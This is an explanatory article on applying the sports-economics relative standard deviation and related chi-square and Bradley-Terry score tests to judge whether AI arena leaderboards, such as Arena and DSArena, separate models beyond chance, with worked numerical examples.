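# The relative standard deviation as a test of whether AI arena leaderboards separate models beyond chance

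## What an arena reports and what the sports ratio measures

An AI arena is a platform that ranks AI models on a leaderboard using many votes from users. A user types a prompt, two models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. The best-known platform is Arena, which started as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was named LMArena until January 2026.

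Part of the spread on any such leaderboard is luck. Two equally good models will almost never finish with the same share of wins, just as two people who each toss a fair coin a hundred times rarely get the same number of heads. A model can therefore rank first even if all the models are equally good.

Sports economists have the same problem with league tables. Since the late 1980s they have used the relative standard deviation, which divides the observed standard deviation of teams' win percentages by the one expected if all teams were equally good. A value near 1 means that win percentages vary about as much as they would if every game were a coin flip, and a value well above 1 means that some teams are probably stronger than others. The same ratio works for an arena if we carefully define what results we would expect from equally good models.

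### How votes become ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the procedure that later arenas have copied. In each comparison, called a battle, the site draws two models, hides their names and sends both the user's prompt. Users write their own prompts on any topic, and they can keep chatting if they can't choose a winner after one answer. They then vote for one model or the other, "tie" or "both are bad", and see the names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings.

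By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

Most arenas are much smaller than that. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model. Over four days, they asked people at a conference and online to compare the results blind. They received 1,685 votes in ordinary battles and kept 1,291 after their checks. Voters picked a winner in 1,003 of these, called 159 a tie and marked 129 "both are bad", so more than a fifth had no winner.

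The simplest summary of such votes is a model's win rate: its wins, plus half its ties, divided by its battles. With $W_i$ wins and $T_i$ ties in $G_i$ battles, model $i$ has the win rate

$$w_i = \frac{W_i + T_i/2}{G_i}.$$

Counting each tie as half a win, a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 0.6. Huang and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie, so every accepted vote stays in the calculation.

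A win rate depends on the opposition, though, and arenas do not pair models evenly. A model that meets mostly weak opponents gets a flattering one. Arenas therefore rank by the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, $\xi$, and makes the log-odds of winning equal to the difference in strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}.$$

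The platform fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Adding 5 to every strength changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths. The platform at first used Elo scores, the running ratings used in chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because these are better suited to statistical estimation.

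Leaderboards show these strengths on a chess-like scale. Huang and colleagues, who follow Arena's method, divide each strength by ln 10, multiply by 400, and shift the results so that the average model sits at 1000. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are two ratings on this scale, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

A 100-point gap gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point gap gives it a 91% chance. The two leaders in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520, were 7 points apart, so Carbon had a 51% chance of beating Argon. The multiplying and adding that set the scale are, as Arena says, "purely cosmetic" and don't change the predictions. Unlike raw win rates, Arena's default ratings also adjust for the length and formatting of answers, so the percentages apply to answers of similar style.

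The Bradley-Terry model rates each AI model with a single number, which is a strong assumption. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the failure matters mainly to people interested in a particular pair, such as a developer comparing a new version with the old one.

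### What Arena publishes

Each row of the leaderboard lists a model's rank, rating with margin of error, number of votes, price and rank spread. Arena defines the rank spread as the best and worst rank the model could hold, given all models' confidence intervals. In one snapshot, the leader had a rating of 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had a rating of 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes.

The leaderboard rows do not give win rates or show which models faced each other, so computing the sports ratio requires the votes themselves. Arena shares some of these, with the prompt, the two models and the outcome of each battle. LMArena also released its ranking code as a Python package, Arena-Rank, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, and stated that the same code powers all the leaderboards on its site.

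The worked example for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package loads a public file of roughly 140,000 votes and uses three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. Counting the rows gives every model's win rate and the full table of matchups, which is all the basic ratio needs. In the sample output on the package's page, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first at 1124 (interval 1118 to 1131), and an earlier preview of the same model is second at 1098 (interval 1082 to 1114). A ratio from this file would describe only the models and votes in it, not the nine million votes behind the current leaderboard.

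Arena has also released the whole history of its published leaderboards. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses that history and reports that each snapshot contains ratings, rating variances and vote counts. These data are useful for following ratings over time, but they cannot replace win totals.

### Why a margin of error on each model is not enough

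Chance alone can produce rating gaps that look meaningful. Suppose ten models each have about 100 battles, with no ties and a 50% chance of winning each one. The luckiest model will typically win around 58% of its battles and the unluckiest around 42%. A Bradley-Terry fit will then put the two roughly 100 points apart. That gap implies that the top model would beat the bottom one 64% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

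Margins of error help distinguish real differences from luck, but each applies to only one model. A leaderboard of 427 models has 90,951 pairs, and among that many, some intervals would fail to overlap by luck even if all the models were identical. It would therefore help to have a single number that compares the spread of scores across the whole leaderboard with the spread expected from luck alone.

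### The ratio in sports economics

Economists who study sport call the evenness of a league its competitive balance. King and Owen (2012), in *Simulating distributions of competitive balance measures in sports leagues*, explain why they measure it. Under a hypothesis Simon Rottenberg proposed in 1956, uncertain results draw bigger crowds and television audiences. But in a free market, richer teams can buy better players, and matches become predictable. Leagues use this argument in antitrust cases to defend salary caps, player drafts and revenue sharing, restrictions that would not survive in other industries. Courts and league offices need a measure of competitive balance to judge whether such a rule is needed or has worked.

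The obvious measure is the standard deviation of the teams' win percentages at the end of the season. But it mixes differences in strength with luck, and luck matters more in a short season. Roger Noll in 1988 and Gerald Scully in 1989 proposed the same ratio to correct for this. *Una guía práctica para medir el balance competitivo* (Humphreys, 2019) notes that some economists therefore call it the Noll-Scully ratio. James Quirk and Rodney Fort used it in the 1990s, and in 2012 King and Owen described it as the most common measure in the field.

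The ratio has two ingredients. The actual standard deviation (ASD) is the spread of the observed win rates around one half. For $N$ teams, or $N$ models, it is

$$\text{ASD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i - 0.5\right)^2}.$$

The centre is 0.5, the average win rate when all teams play equally often, because each game produces exactly one win, or two half-wins if it is drawn. Since this average is known in advance, the divisor is $N$, which King and Owen accept for this case. Some textbooks divide by $N-1$, which is right when the average has to be estimated from the data.

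The idealised standard deviation (ISD) is the spread that chance alone would produce if all teams were equally strong. When every team plays $G$ games without ties and wins each with probability one half, the binomial distribution gives

$$\text{ISD} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

With 100 games the ISD is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 10,000 games it is half a percentage point. The relative standard deviation (RSD) is the first divided by the second:

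$$\text{RSD} = \frac{\text{ASD}}{\text{ISD}}.$$

Humphreys gives an example from 2016 that shows why dividing by the ISD is useful. The ratio was 1.68 for Major League Baseball, where each team plays 162 games, and 1.60 for the National Football League, where each team then played 16. Multiplying each ratio by the league's ISD gives actual standard deviations of about 0.066 for baseball and 0.20 for football. Football's standard deviation is about three times baseball's, but after allowing for the length of the season, the two leagues are about equally balanced, with football slightly more so.

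The ratio can fall below 1 because the ISD is the typical deviation that equal teams produce, while the smallest possible ASD is zero, when every team finishes with the same record. In a league of truly equal teams, the ratio will land below 1 roughly half the time. Such values have confused people. King and Owen cite one critic who objected that a league cannot be more equal than perfectly balanced.

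In chemistry and many other fields, "relative standard deviation" means the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. King and Owen treat the coefficient of variation as a separate measure from the RSD. It is not helpful for win rates, because with a mean of 0.5 it is twice the ASD however many games each team has played. Software with a function called "RSD" will very likely compute the coefficient of variation.

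The term "idealised" can also mislead. It describes an imaginary league used as a reference point, without implying that such a league would be desirable. King and Owen think perfect balance is almost certainly not the best state for a league, but they don't say what the best state is.

### Taking the ratio to an arena

In sport a low ratio is often welcome because it means supporters of most teams have something to hope for. People who run or read an arena usually prefer a high ratio, because they want to tell models apart. A ratio near 1 would mean that the votes so far have not separated the models. That could be because the models are about equally good or because there are too few votes, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

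Searches in December 2026 found no published use of the ratio on an AI leaderboard, so its use here is an adaptation, and calculations about arenas that cite no source are new. Some arenas allow for chance in other ways. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the code they write, and reports which models beat which others by a statistically significant margin. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other beat significantly on any of the three measures. That result is based on measurements of running programs, not votes, and it compares one model with its rivals rather than measuring the spread of the whole field.

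*When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (2026) borrows in the other direction, applying paired-comparison models of the Bradley-Terry family to competitive balance in sports, partly because existing measures mostly use realised results. The RSD is one of those older measures. It uses win totals without estimating strengths, so it is easy to compute but does not adjust for differences in schedule.

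The spread on Arena's full text leaderboard almost certainly exceeds chance, because the top and bottom models are more than 250 points apart and most models have thousands of votes. The test is more useful for small arenas, single categories and groups of models with similar ratings. *RSI Arena* rated eleven models in its first round from 795 votes, or about 145 battles per model, and at that size chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Ratings at the top of the large leaderboard are also getting closer together. Raman and colleagues found that the gap in rating points between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, but they did not compare it with a chance baseline. In November 2026 the top ten models on the text leaderboard were within 26 points of each other, so by the formula above the first would beat the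 tenth about 54% of the time.

Testing a leaderboard against chance therefore requires choosing which coin flips to compare it with and checking whether its spread exceeds what they would give. The simplest choice is the equal-strength baseline, under which each model has a probability of one half of winning a decisive battle against any other. That baseline is nearly enough for a football league, where every team plays the same number of games. On Arena, vote counts among roughly the top three hundred models range from 819 to 194,909. If there are no ties, chance alone gives a standard deviation in win rate of about 1.7 percentage points for a model with 819 battles and about 0.1 for the model with 194,909, so no single value of $G$ in the formula for the ISD fits both.

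## Computing and testing the ratio when all models play the same schedule

The ratio is easiest to compute when every pair of models plays the same number of battles, as in a football league where each team plays every other team home and away. With $N$ models and $K$ battles per pair, each model plays $G = K(N-1)$ battles. Real arenas have less regular schedules, but this simple case shows where each part of the test comes from.

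Suppose five models compete and each pair plays 20 battles with no ties, for a total of 200 battles and 80 per model. The models win 48, 44, 40, 36 and 32 battles, so their win rates run from 0.60 down to 0.40. The leader has won 50% more battles than the last model, which looks like a real difference in quality.

### The spread that chance produces

Under the equal-strength baseline, every battle is a fair coin flip. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average score is 0.5 and every score lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the variance of one battle is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Variances of independent flips add up, which gives a model's total wins $W_i$ a variance of $G/4$. The win rate is $W_i/G$, and dividing a quantity by $G$ divides its variance by $G^2$:

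$$\operatorname{Var}(w_i) = \frac{G/4}{G^2} = \frac{1}{4G}, \qquad \text{ISD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4G}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

*What is the most competitive sport?* (Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, 2005) describes the same process as a random walk. A team's wins typically differ from half its games by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{G}$, so the spread in win rates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{G}$. Halving the chance spread therefore takes four times as many battles.

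In the example, the ISD is $0.5/\sqrt{80} = 0.056$. The win rates differ from 0.5 by 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10, so

$$\text{ASD} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025 + 0.01}{5}} = 0.071, \qquad \text{RSD} = \frac{0.071}{0.056} = 1.26.$$

*How often does the best team win?* (2017) defines the ratio using win totals, which give the same answer. The standard deviation of the wins is 5.66 and chance alone would give 4.47, so the ratio is again 1.26.

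### Why the divisor is N

The ASD divides by $N$ because the average win rate is known to be 0.5. The choice of divisor matters most when there are few models. Under the equal-strength baseline, each squared deviation $(w_i - 0.5)^2$ has an expected value of exactly $1/(4G)$, the square of the ISD. The mean of the $N$ squared deviations has the same expected value, even though the models' results depend on each other, because expected values add whether or not the terms are independent. The squared ratio therefore averages exactly 1.

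Dividing by $N$ in the standard deviation makes the squared ratio, which the test uses, average 1 when the models are equal. Dividing by $N-1$ would make it average $N/(N-1)$, which is 1.25 for five models and 1.11 for ten. Neither divisor makes the unsquared ratio average exactly 1. For five equal models, it averages about 0.94 with $N$, because taking a square root lowers the average, and about 1.05 with $N-1$. In a spreadsheet, the "population" standard deviation function divides by $N$.

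Michael Mauboussin's measure of luck, proposed in 2012, uses the other divisor, $N-1$. Gilbert and Wells (2018) describe it in *Ludometrics* as the variance of win rates under pure luck divided by the observed variance. It would equal $1/\text{RSD}^2$ if the observed variance were calculated with $N$. For the five models above, the share of luck is 50% with $N-1$ and 62.5% with $N$.

### From the ratio to a test

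A ratio above 1 is weak evidence that the models differ, because five equal models will produce one about 41% of the time, and ten equal models about 44%. To judge a ratio of 1.26, we need to know how often equal models would reach it.

Win rates are not independent, because every win for one model is a loss for another. For example, if there are only two models and one wins 60 of 100 battles, the other must have won 40, and the RSD is 2. The second win rate adds no information, so the evidence is equivalent to 60 heads in 100 coin flips. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under the baseline, is then approximately 0.046. Treating the two win rates as separate evidence would wrongly lower it to 0.018 under the same approximation.

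With more models the dependence is weaker, and we can calculate it. Models $i$ and $j$ meet $K$ times. Each meeting contributes a covariance of −1/4 between their win totals, since one wins exactly when the other loses. Each total has variance $G/4 = K(N-1)/4$, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{-K/4}{K(N-1)/4} = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

For five models this is −0.25. The dependence also goes beyond simple correlation. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (Malinovsky, 2026) relies on a proof that such scores are "negatively associated", which roughly means that high scores for one group of players never make high scores for the remaining players more likely.

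The next step is to put the win rates on a common scale. Let $z_i = (w_i - 0.5)/\text{ISD}$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these numbers add up to $N \cdot \text{RSD}^2$. Now shrink each one slightly:

$$d_i = z_i\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Each $d_i$ has variance $(N-1)/N$, and each pair has covariance $-1/N$. Drawing $N$ independent standard normal numbers and subtracting their average from each gives the same variances and covariances. With many battles, win totals are close to normally distributed, so the $d_i$ behave like the numbers left after that subtraction.

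The sum of squares of such numbers is a textbook case. It follows a chi-square distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of $N-1$ squared independent standard normal numbers. There are $N-1$ of them because the last model's wins follow from everyone else's. Therefore

$$(N-1)\,\text{RSD}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2 \;\approx\; \chi^2_{N-1}.$$

Statisticians had this test before economists had the ratio. It appears in Herbert A. David's 1988 monograph on paired comparisons, the standard work on experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. In terms of win totals, David's statistic is

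$$D = \frac{4\sum_i (W_i - G/2)^2}{NK},$$

which equals $(N-1)\,\text{RSD}^2$ exactly. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, a 1997 thesis from Simon Fraser University, derives the correlation by David's method. The total number of wins can't vary, so its variance is zero, and that forces the correlation between any two models to be $-1/(N-1)$. Starks had already proposed a test using the sum of squared scores, with a chi-square approximation for larger experiments, in the dissertation *Tests of significance for experiments involving paired comparisons* (1958). That was thirty years before Noll proposed the ratio.

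The test can also be derived from the Bradley-Terry model, which arenas use to compute ratings. If all strengths start equal and the strength of model $i$ rises slightly, the log-likelihood of the votes changes at a rate of $W_i - G/2$, the number of wins above or below half. A score test uses these slopes, and on a balanced schedule the score test for equal strengths is the same as David's test. *Rank Tests for Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Several Treatments* (Mehra, 1964) lists an alternative, the Bradley-Terry likelihood ratio test. It requires fitting all the strengths first, and with many battles it should give nearly the same answer when the models are close to equal.

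### How large the ratio has to be

Dividing a chi-square critical value by $N-1$ and taking the square root turns it into a critical ratio. The table gives the values for leaderboards of equally strong models.

| Number of models | 5% of ratios fall below | 5% of ratios exceed | 1% of ratios exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
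| 50 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

A ratio of 1.2 is strong evidence of real differences among a hundred models, but could easily arise by chance among ten. The table leaves out the number of battles because the ISD already accounts for it. King and Owen checked this by simulating leagues of ten equally strong teams, 1,000 seasons at a time. As they raised the number of rounds from two to ten, the standard deviation of the results fell, but the distribution of the RSD did not change. But when strengths differ, the ratio grows with the number of battles.

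For the five models in the example, the statistic is $4 \times 1.6 = 6.4$ on 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.17. Equal models would show a spread at least this wide about one time in six, so the gap between the leader's 48 wins and the last model's 32 could easily be luck. Testing only those two models against each other would be wrong, because that test is valid only for a pair chosen in advance, and we picked these two for being the furthest apart. It would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is too small.

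If each pair fights 80 battles instead of 20 and the win rates stay the same, the ASD is still 0.071, but the ISD halves to 0.028. The ratio becomes 2.53, the statistic 25.6 and the p-value about 0.00004. With these win rates, the result first becomes significant at the 5% level at 30 battles per pair.

The p-value of 0.17 doesn't show that the models are equal either. If their true win rates were 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, a test with 20 battles per pair would detect a difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 37 battles per pair.

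Sports leagues often pass this test easily. The 1997 thesis applies it to the 1995–96 Scottish football season, when ten teams played 36 games each. If a draw counts as half a win, Rangers finished with 30 wins and Falkirk with 9. The coin-flip formula gives a ratio of 2.2 and a statistic of 43.9, above the 16.9 needed at the 5% level. The thesis reports a statistic of 57.3 because it also allows for draws and home advantage, which reduce the spread expected from chance.

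*When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* argues that measures based on final standings cannot separate differences in ability from the randomness of individual matches. This is true of the ASD and of an RSD reported without a test. The chi-square test partly answers the objection by showing whether randomness alone could plausibly explain the spread, but it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from ability.

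The 5% error rate also assumes a single test on a number of votes chosen beforehand. Someone who checks a live leaderboard every day and stops at the first significant ratio will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. For results that arrive over time, Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo (2025), in *An interpretable and probabilistic competitive balance metric for sports leagues*, instead look for the round after which the spread of points permanently leaves the range likely in a perfectly balanced tournament. They found such a round in all but 5% of 1,539 seasons across four sports.

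### How good the approximation is

Computing exact probabilities is practical only for the smallest tournaments. According to Malinovsky, Percy MacMahon did so in 1923 for up to nine equally strong players, with each pair playing once and no draws. With ten players, there are already $2^{45}$ possible sets of results, or about 35 trillion.

The chi-square approximation is close enough for most purposes. The 1997 thesis simulated 10,000 tournaments for each of several designs. For ten teams with 18 games each, its results imply a 5% critical ratio of 1.37, which matches the chi-square value to two decimal places. The 1% critical ratio was 1.51, while the approximation gives 1.55, which is slightly too strict. Most arenas have far more than 18 battles per model.

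A simulation can test the ratio without the approximation. Each run keeps the list of battles, replaces every outcome with a coin flip and computes the ratio. After 10,000 runs, the p-value is the share of simulated ratios at least as large as the real one. The same program works when models have different numbers of battles, but the formula for the ISD then has to change.

### Ratios below 1

Ratios below 1 are normal, since the ISD is a typical spread and not a minimum. The critic who objected to them, Goossens, in *Competitive balance in European football*, proposed dividing the ASD by its largest possible value instead. The spread is largest when the best team wins every game, the second-best wins every game except those against the best, and so on down the table. For $N$ teams on a balanced schedule, King and Owen give this maximum as

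$$\text{ASD}_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{12(N-1)}}.$$

The largest possible standard deviation of win rates is 0.354 for five models, so the example scores 0.071/0.354 = 0.20. This measure is easier to read because it always lies between 0 and 1. It can't replace the ratio as a test, because it is 0.20 with either 20 or 80 battles per pair, although the first result could easily be luck and the second almost certainly isn't.

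The test for differences in strength uses only high ratios, but a very low ratio is worth investigating too. One in twenty leaderboards of equal models will fall below the lower values in the table by chance. If a ratio is well below them, the coin-flip baseline is probably wrong for that arena. Ties can cause this, since a battle that gives each model half a win adds nothing to the spread. Someone may also have invented or edited votes to make the results look fair, and made them too even.

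A low ratio can also come from models that beat each other in circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bruss and Ferguson (2018) suggest rejecting equal skill when the sum of squared total scores is too large, and connect this test to a 1940 statistic that counts these "circular triads". If each pair meets once and there are no ties, the number of triads depends only on the sum of squared wins, and a narrower spread of wins means more triads.

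Repeated battles can hide the same pattern. If each of eleven models beats five of the others 90% of the time and loses to the other five 90% of the time, every model's expected win rate is 0.5, yet no two models are evenly matched. Each battle is more predictable than a coin flip, with a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the ratio will typically be about 0.6. Fewer than 5% of leaderboards of eleven equal models would have a ratio that low.

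## Correcting the baseline when models have different numbers of battles

The coin-flip formula for the ISD uses a single number of battles, $G$, for all models, but models in an arena rarely have the same number. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for data analysis. A user uploads a dataset with a question, two AI models each write a full report on it, and the user picks the better report before seeing the models' names. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had 551 battles and Claude Sonnet 5 only 102, probably because users choose one of the two models and the platform supplies the other.

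If all models are equally strong, the win rate of a model with $n_i$ battles has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n_i}$. That is 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Chance alone therefore tends to put models with few battles near the top or bottom of the table. The confidence intervals on DSArena's ratings are also wider for models with fewer battles. The interval is 146 points wide for Claude Sonnet 5 and 71 points wide for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had 476 battles.

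### The harmonic mean of the battle counts

The variance of a win rate depends on $1/n_i$, and the average of $1/n_i$ is not the same as 1 divided by the average of $n_i$. Putting the average number of battles into the old formula therefore gives the wrong answer.

The variances themselves are what we need to average. Under the equal-strength baseline, each squared deviation $(w_i - 0.5)^2$ has an expected value of $0.25/n_i$. Averaging over the models, as in the balanced case, gives

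$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASD}^2] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{0.25}{n_i} = \frac{0.25}{H}, \qquad H = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/n_i}, \qquad \text{ISD} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{H}}.$$

The number $H$ is the harmonic mean of the battle counts. A few small counts can pull it far below the arithmetic mean. For example, the smallest and largest vote counts quoted earlier from Arena's text leaderboard were 819 and 194,909. Their arithmetic mean is 97,864 and their harmonic mean is 1,631. For a leaderboard of those two models, the arithmetic mean would give an ISD of 0.16 percentage points instead of the correct 1.24.

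The arithmetic mean of the battle counts exceeds the harmonic mean whenever the counts differ. Using the arithmetic mean therefore makes the ISD too small and the ratio too large, which biases the test towards finding differences that aren't there.

The same correction follows from work on sports schedules. *Competitive balance with unbalanced schedules* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2019) derives how much luck inflates the squared ASD when the number of games can vary between pairs of teams. The formula is long because it allows any set of win probabilities. If every probability is one half, it reduces to the average of $0.25/n_i$.

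Uneven counts also affect the ASD slightly. The win rates in a balanced league always average exactly 0.5, but those in an uneven one may not, because the average weights every model equally, regardless of its number of battles. The deviations should still be measured from 0.5, every model's expected win rate under the baseline. A spreadsheet's standard deviation function measures them from the average of the data instead, so it no longer gives the right ASD.

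### The ratio for DSArena

Sun and colleagues publish the number of battles and wins for each model. Every vote has a winner, so there are no ties. The last two columns of this table and the ratios below it are new calculations from those counts.

| Model | Battles | Wins | Win rate | Chance standard deviation (points) | Distance from 50%, in chance standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
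| Claude Opus 5 | 366 | 324 | 88.5% | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 551 | 433 | 78.6% | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 147 | 105 | 71.4% | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 | 69 | 67.6% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 476 | 238 | 50.0% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 106 | 48 | 45.3% | 4.9 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 127 | 59 | 46.5% | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 465 | 202 | 43.4% | 2.3 | −2.8 |
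| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 449 | 171 | 38.1% | 2.4 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 463 | 180 | 38.9% | 2.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 527 | 166 | 31.5% | 2.2 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 297 | 43 | 14.5% | 2.9 | −12.2 |

The squared deviations from 0.5 average 0.0418, which gives an ASD of 0.2045. The arithmetic mean of the battle counts, 340, gives an ISD of 0.0271 and a ratio of 7.5. The harmonic mean, 229, gives the correct values, an ISD of 0.0330 and a ratio of 6.2. Most of the difference comes from four models that have fewer than 150 battles each. They account for 12% of all appearances but 65% of the variance that chance would produce.

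Both ratios are far above 1, so either would lead to the conclusion that DSArena's models are not equal. Mistakenly using the arithmetic mean matters more when the models are close. With this pattern of battle counts, it inflates any ratio by 22%. A correct ratio of 1.2 would become 1.46, which is above the 5% critical value of 1.34 for twelve models on a balanced schedule.

### Three models that show what the harmonic mean misses

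With the harmonic mean, the squared ratio averages 1 when the models are equal. A test also requires knowing how the squared ratio varies around that average, and this depends on which models battled each other.

Suppose models A and B have fought each other 80 times and won 40 each. Model C is new. It has fought each of them 10 times and won 8 battles against each.

| Model | Battles | Wins | Win rate |
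|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 42 | 0.467 |
| B | 90 | 42 | 0.467 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 0.800 |

The ASD is 0.175. With the arithmetic mean of 66.7 battles, the ratio is 2.86, and the chi-square test for a balanced schedule gives a p-value of about 0.0003. With the harmonic mean of 41.5 battles, the ratio drops to 2.26 and the p-value rises to about 0.006.

Even the chi-square p-value of 0.006 is too small, because the balanced test requires all win rates to have the same variance and every pair to have the same correlation, which is −0.5 for three models. Here, model C accounts for 69% of the chance variance. The win rates of A and B have a correlation of −0.89 because most of their battles were against each other, while each has a correlation of only −0.24 with C's. If every battle were a coin flip, a ratio at least as large as the observed one would occur about 1.2% of the time, twice the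 chi-square probability.

That 1.2% is the same whichever mean goes into the ISD. The ISD is a constant on a fixed schedule, so changing the mean multiplies the real ratio and every simulated ratio by the same factor. The choice of mean affects the p-value only when someone compares the ratio with a chi-square table. With three equal models on this schedule, that comparison would give a result significant at the 5% level about 15% of the time with the arithmetic mean and about 5% of the time with the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean works well near the 5% level in this example, but it understates p-values for more extreme ratios.

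Simulation fixes the p-value, but the ratio still gives each model's win rate equal weight, so the noise in C's 20 battles can hide a real difference between A and B. Suppose instead that A had beaten B 52–28 and that C had split its battles 5–5 with each. The harmonic ratio would be 1.40, with a p-value of about 0.14, even though A's record against B alone would be fairly strong evidence that the two differ.

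### The equal-strength score test

The score test described for balanced schedules also works on uneven ones. It uses the full table of matchup counts, and its statistic is

$$S = 4\left(W - \tfrac{n}{2}\right)^{\top} L^{+}\left(W - \tfrac{n}{2}\right).$$

Here $W$ lists the models' win totals and $n$ lists their battle totals, so $W - n/2$ is how far each model's wins are above or below half its battles. In the three-model example, these differences are −3 for A, −3 for B and 6 for C.

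The matrix $L$ describes the schedule. Its diagonal holds each model's battle total. Every other entry is minus the number of battles between two models, which we can write as $m_{ij}$ for models $i$ and $j$. For A, B and C in that order,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 90 & -80 & -10 \\ -80 & 90 & -10 \\ -10 & -10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which each model is a point and a line joins any two models that have met. Each row sums to zero because a model's battles against all its opponents add up to its total, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. $L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse on lists of numbers that sum to zero. The symbol $\top$ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number.

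The calculation is easier to follow in two steps. First find a provisional strength $s_i$ for each model, with the strengths summing to zero, such that

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j} m_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j) = W_i - \frac{n_i}{2}$$

for every model. Then multiply each strength by the model's surplus of wins and add the results:

$$S = \sum_i s_i\left(W_i - \frac{n_i}{2}\right).$$

In the example the strengths are −0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. We can check this for C, which met each opponent 10 times with a strength gap of 1.2: $(10 \times 1.2 + 10 \times 1.2)/4 = 6$, which is its surplus. The statistic is then

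$$S = (-3)(-0.4) + (-3)(-0.4) + 6(0.8) = 7.2.$$

If the models are equal, $S$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $N - 1$ degrees of freedom. With $S = 7.2$ and 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.027. Calculating the probability directly from coin flips gives about 0.028, so the approximation works well even though C has only 20 battles.

The score test also performs better in the variant where A beat B 52–28. $S$ is 6.8 and the p-value is 0.034, compared with 0.14 for the harmonic ratio. The score test is therefore less likely than the ratio to give a significant result when the evidence comes from a rarely tested model, and more likely to do so when it comes from well-tested ones.

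### Where the formula comes from

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write the log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model for any set of matchup counts. If model $i$ has strength $u_i$ and beat model $j$ in $Y_{ij}$ of their $m_{ij}$ battles, then

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j}\Big[Y_{ij}(u_i - u_j) - m_{ij}\log\big(1 + e^{u_i - u_j}\big)\Big].$$

The score test uses the slopes of this function at equal strengths. As before, the slope for model $i$ is its surplus of wins, $W_i - n_i/2$.

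Steep slopes can come from luck, so the test compares them with the variation expected from chance. This requires the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) shows that for this model it is the Laplacian with each pair's entry multiplied by a weight, the probability that the first model wins times the probability that it loses. The weight shrinks as the gap in strength between two models grows, because lopsided battles are less informative. When all models are equally strong, the weight is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 1/4$ for every pair, so the information matrix is $L/4$.

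The score statistic is the product of the slopes, the inverse of the information, and the slopes again. The information is $L/4$ and its inverse is $4L^{+}$, which gives the formula for $S$.

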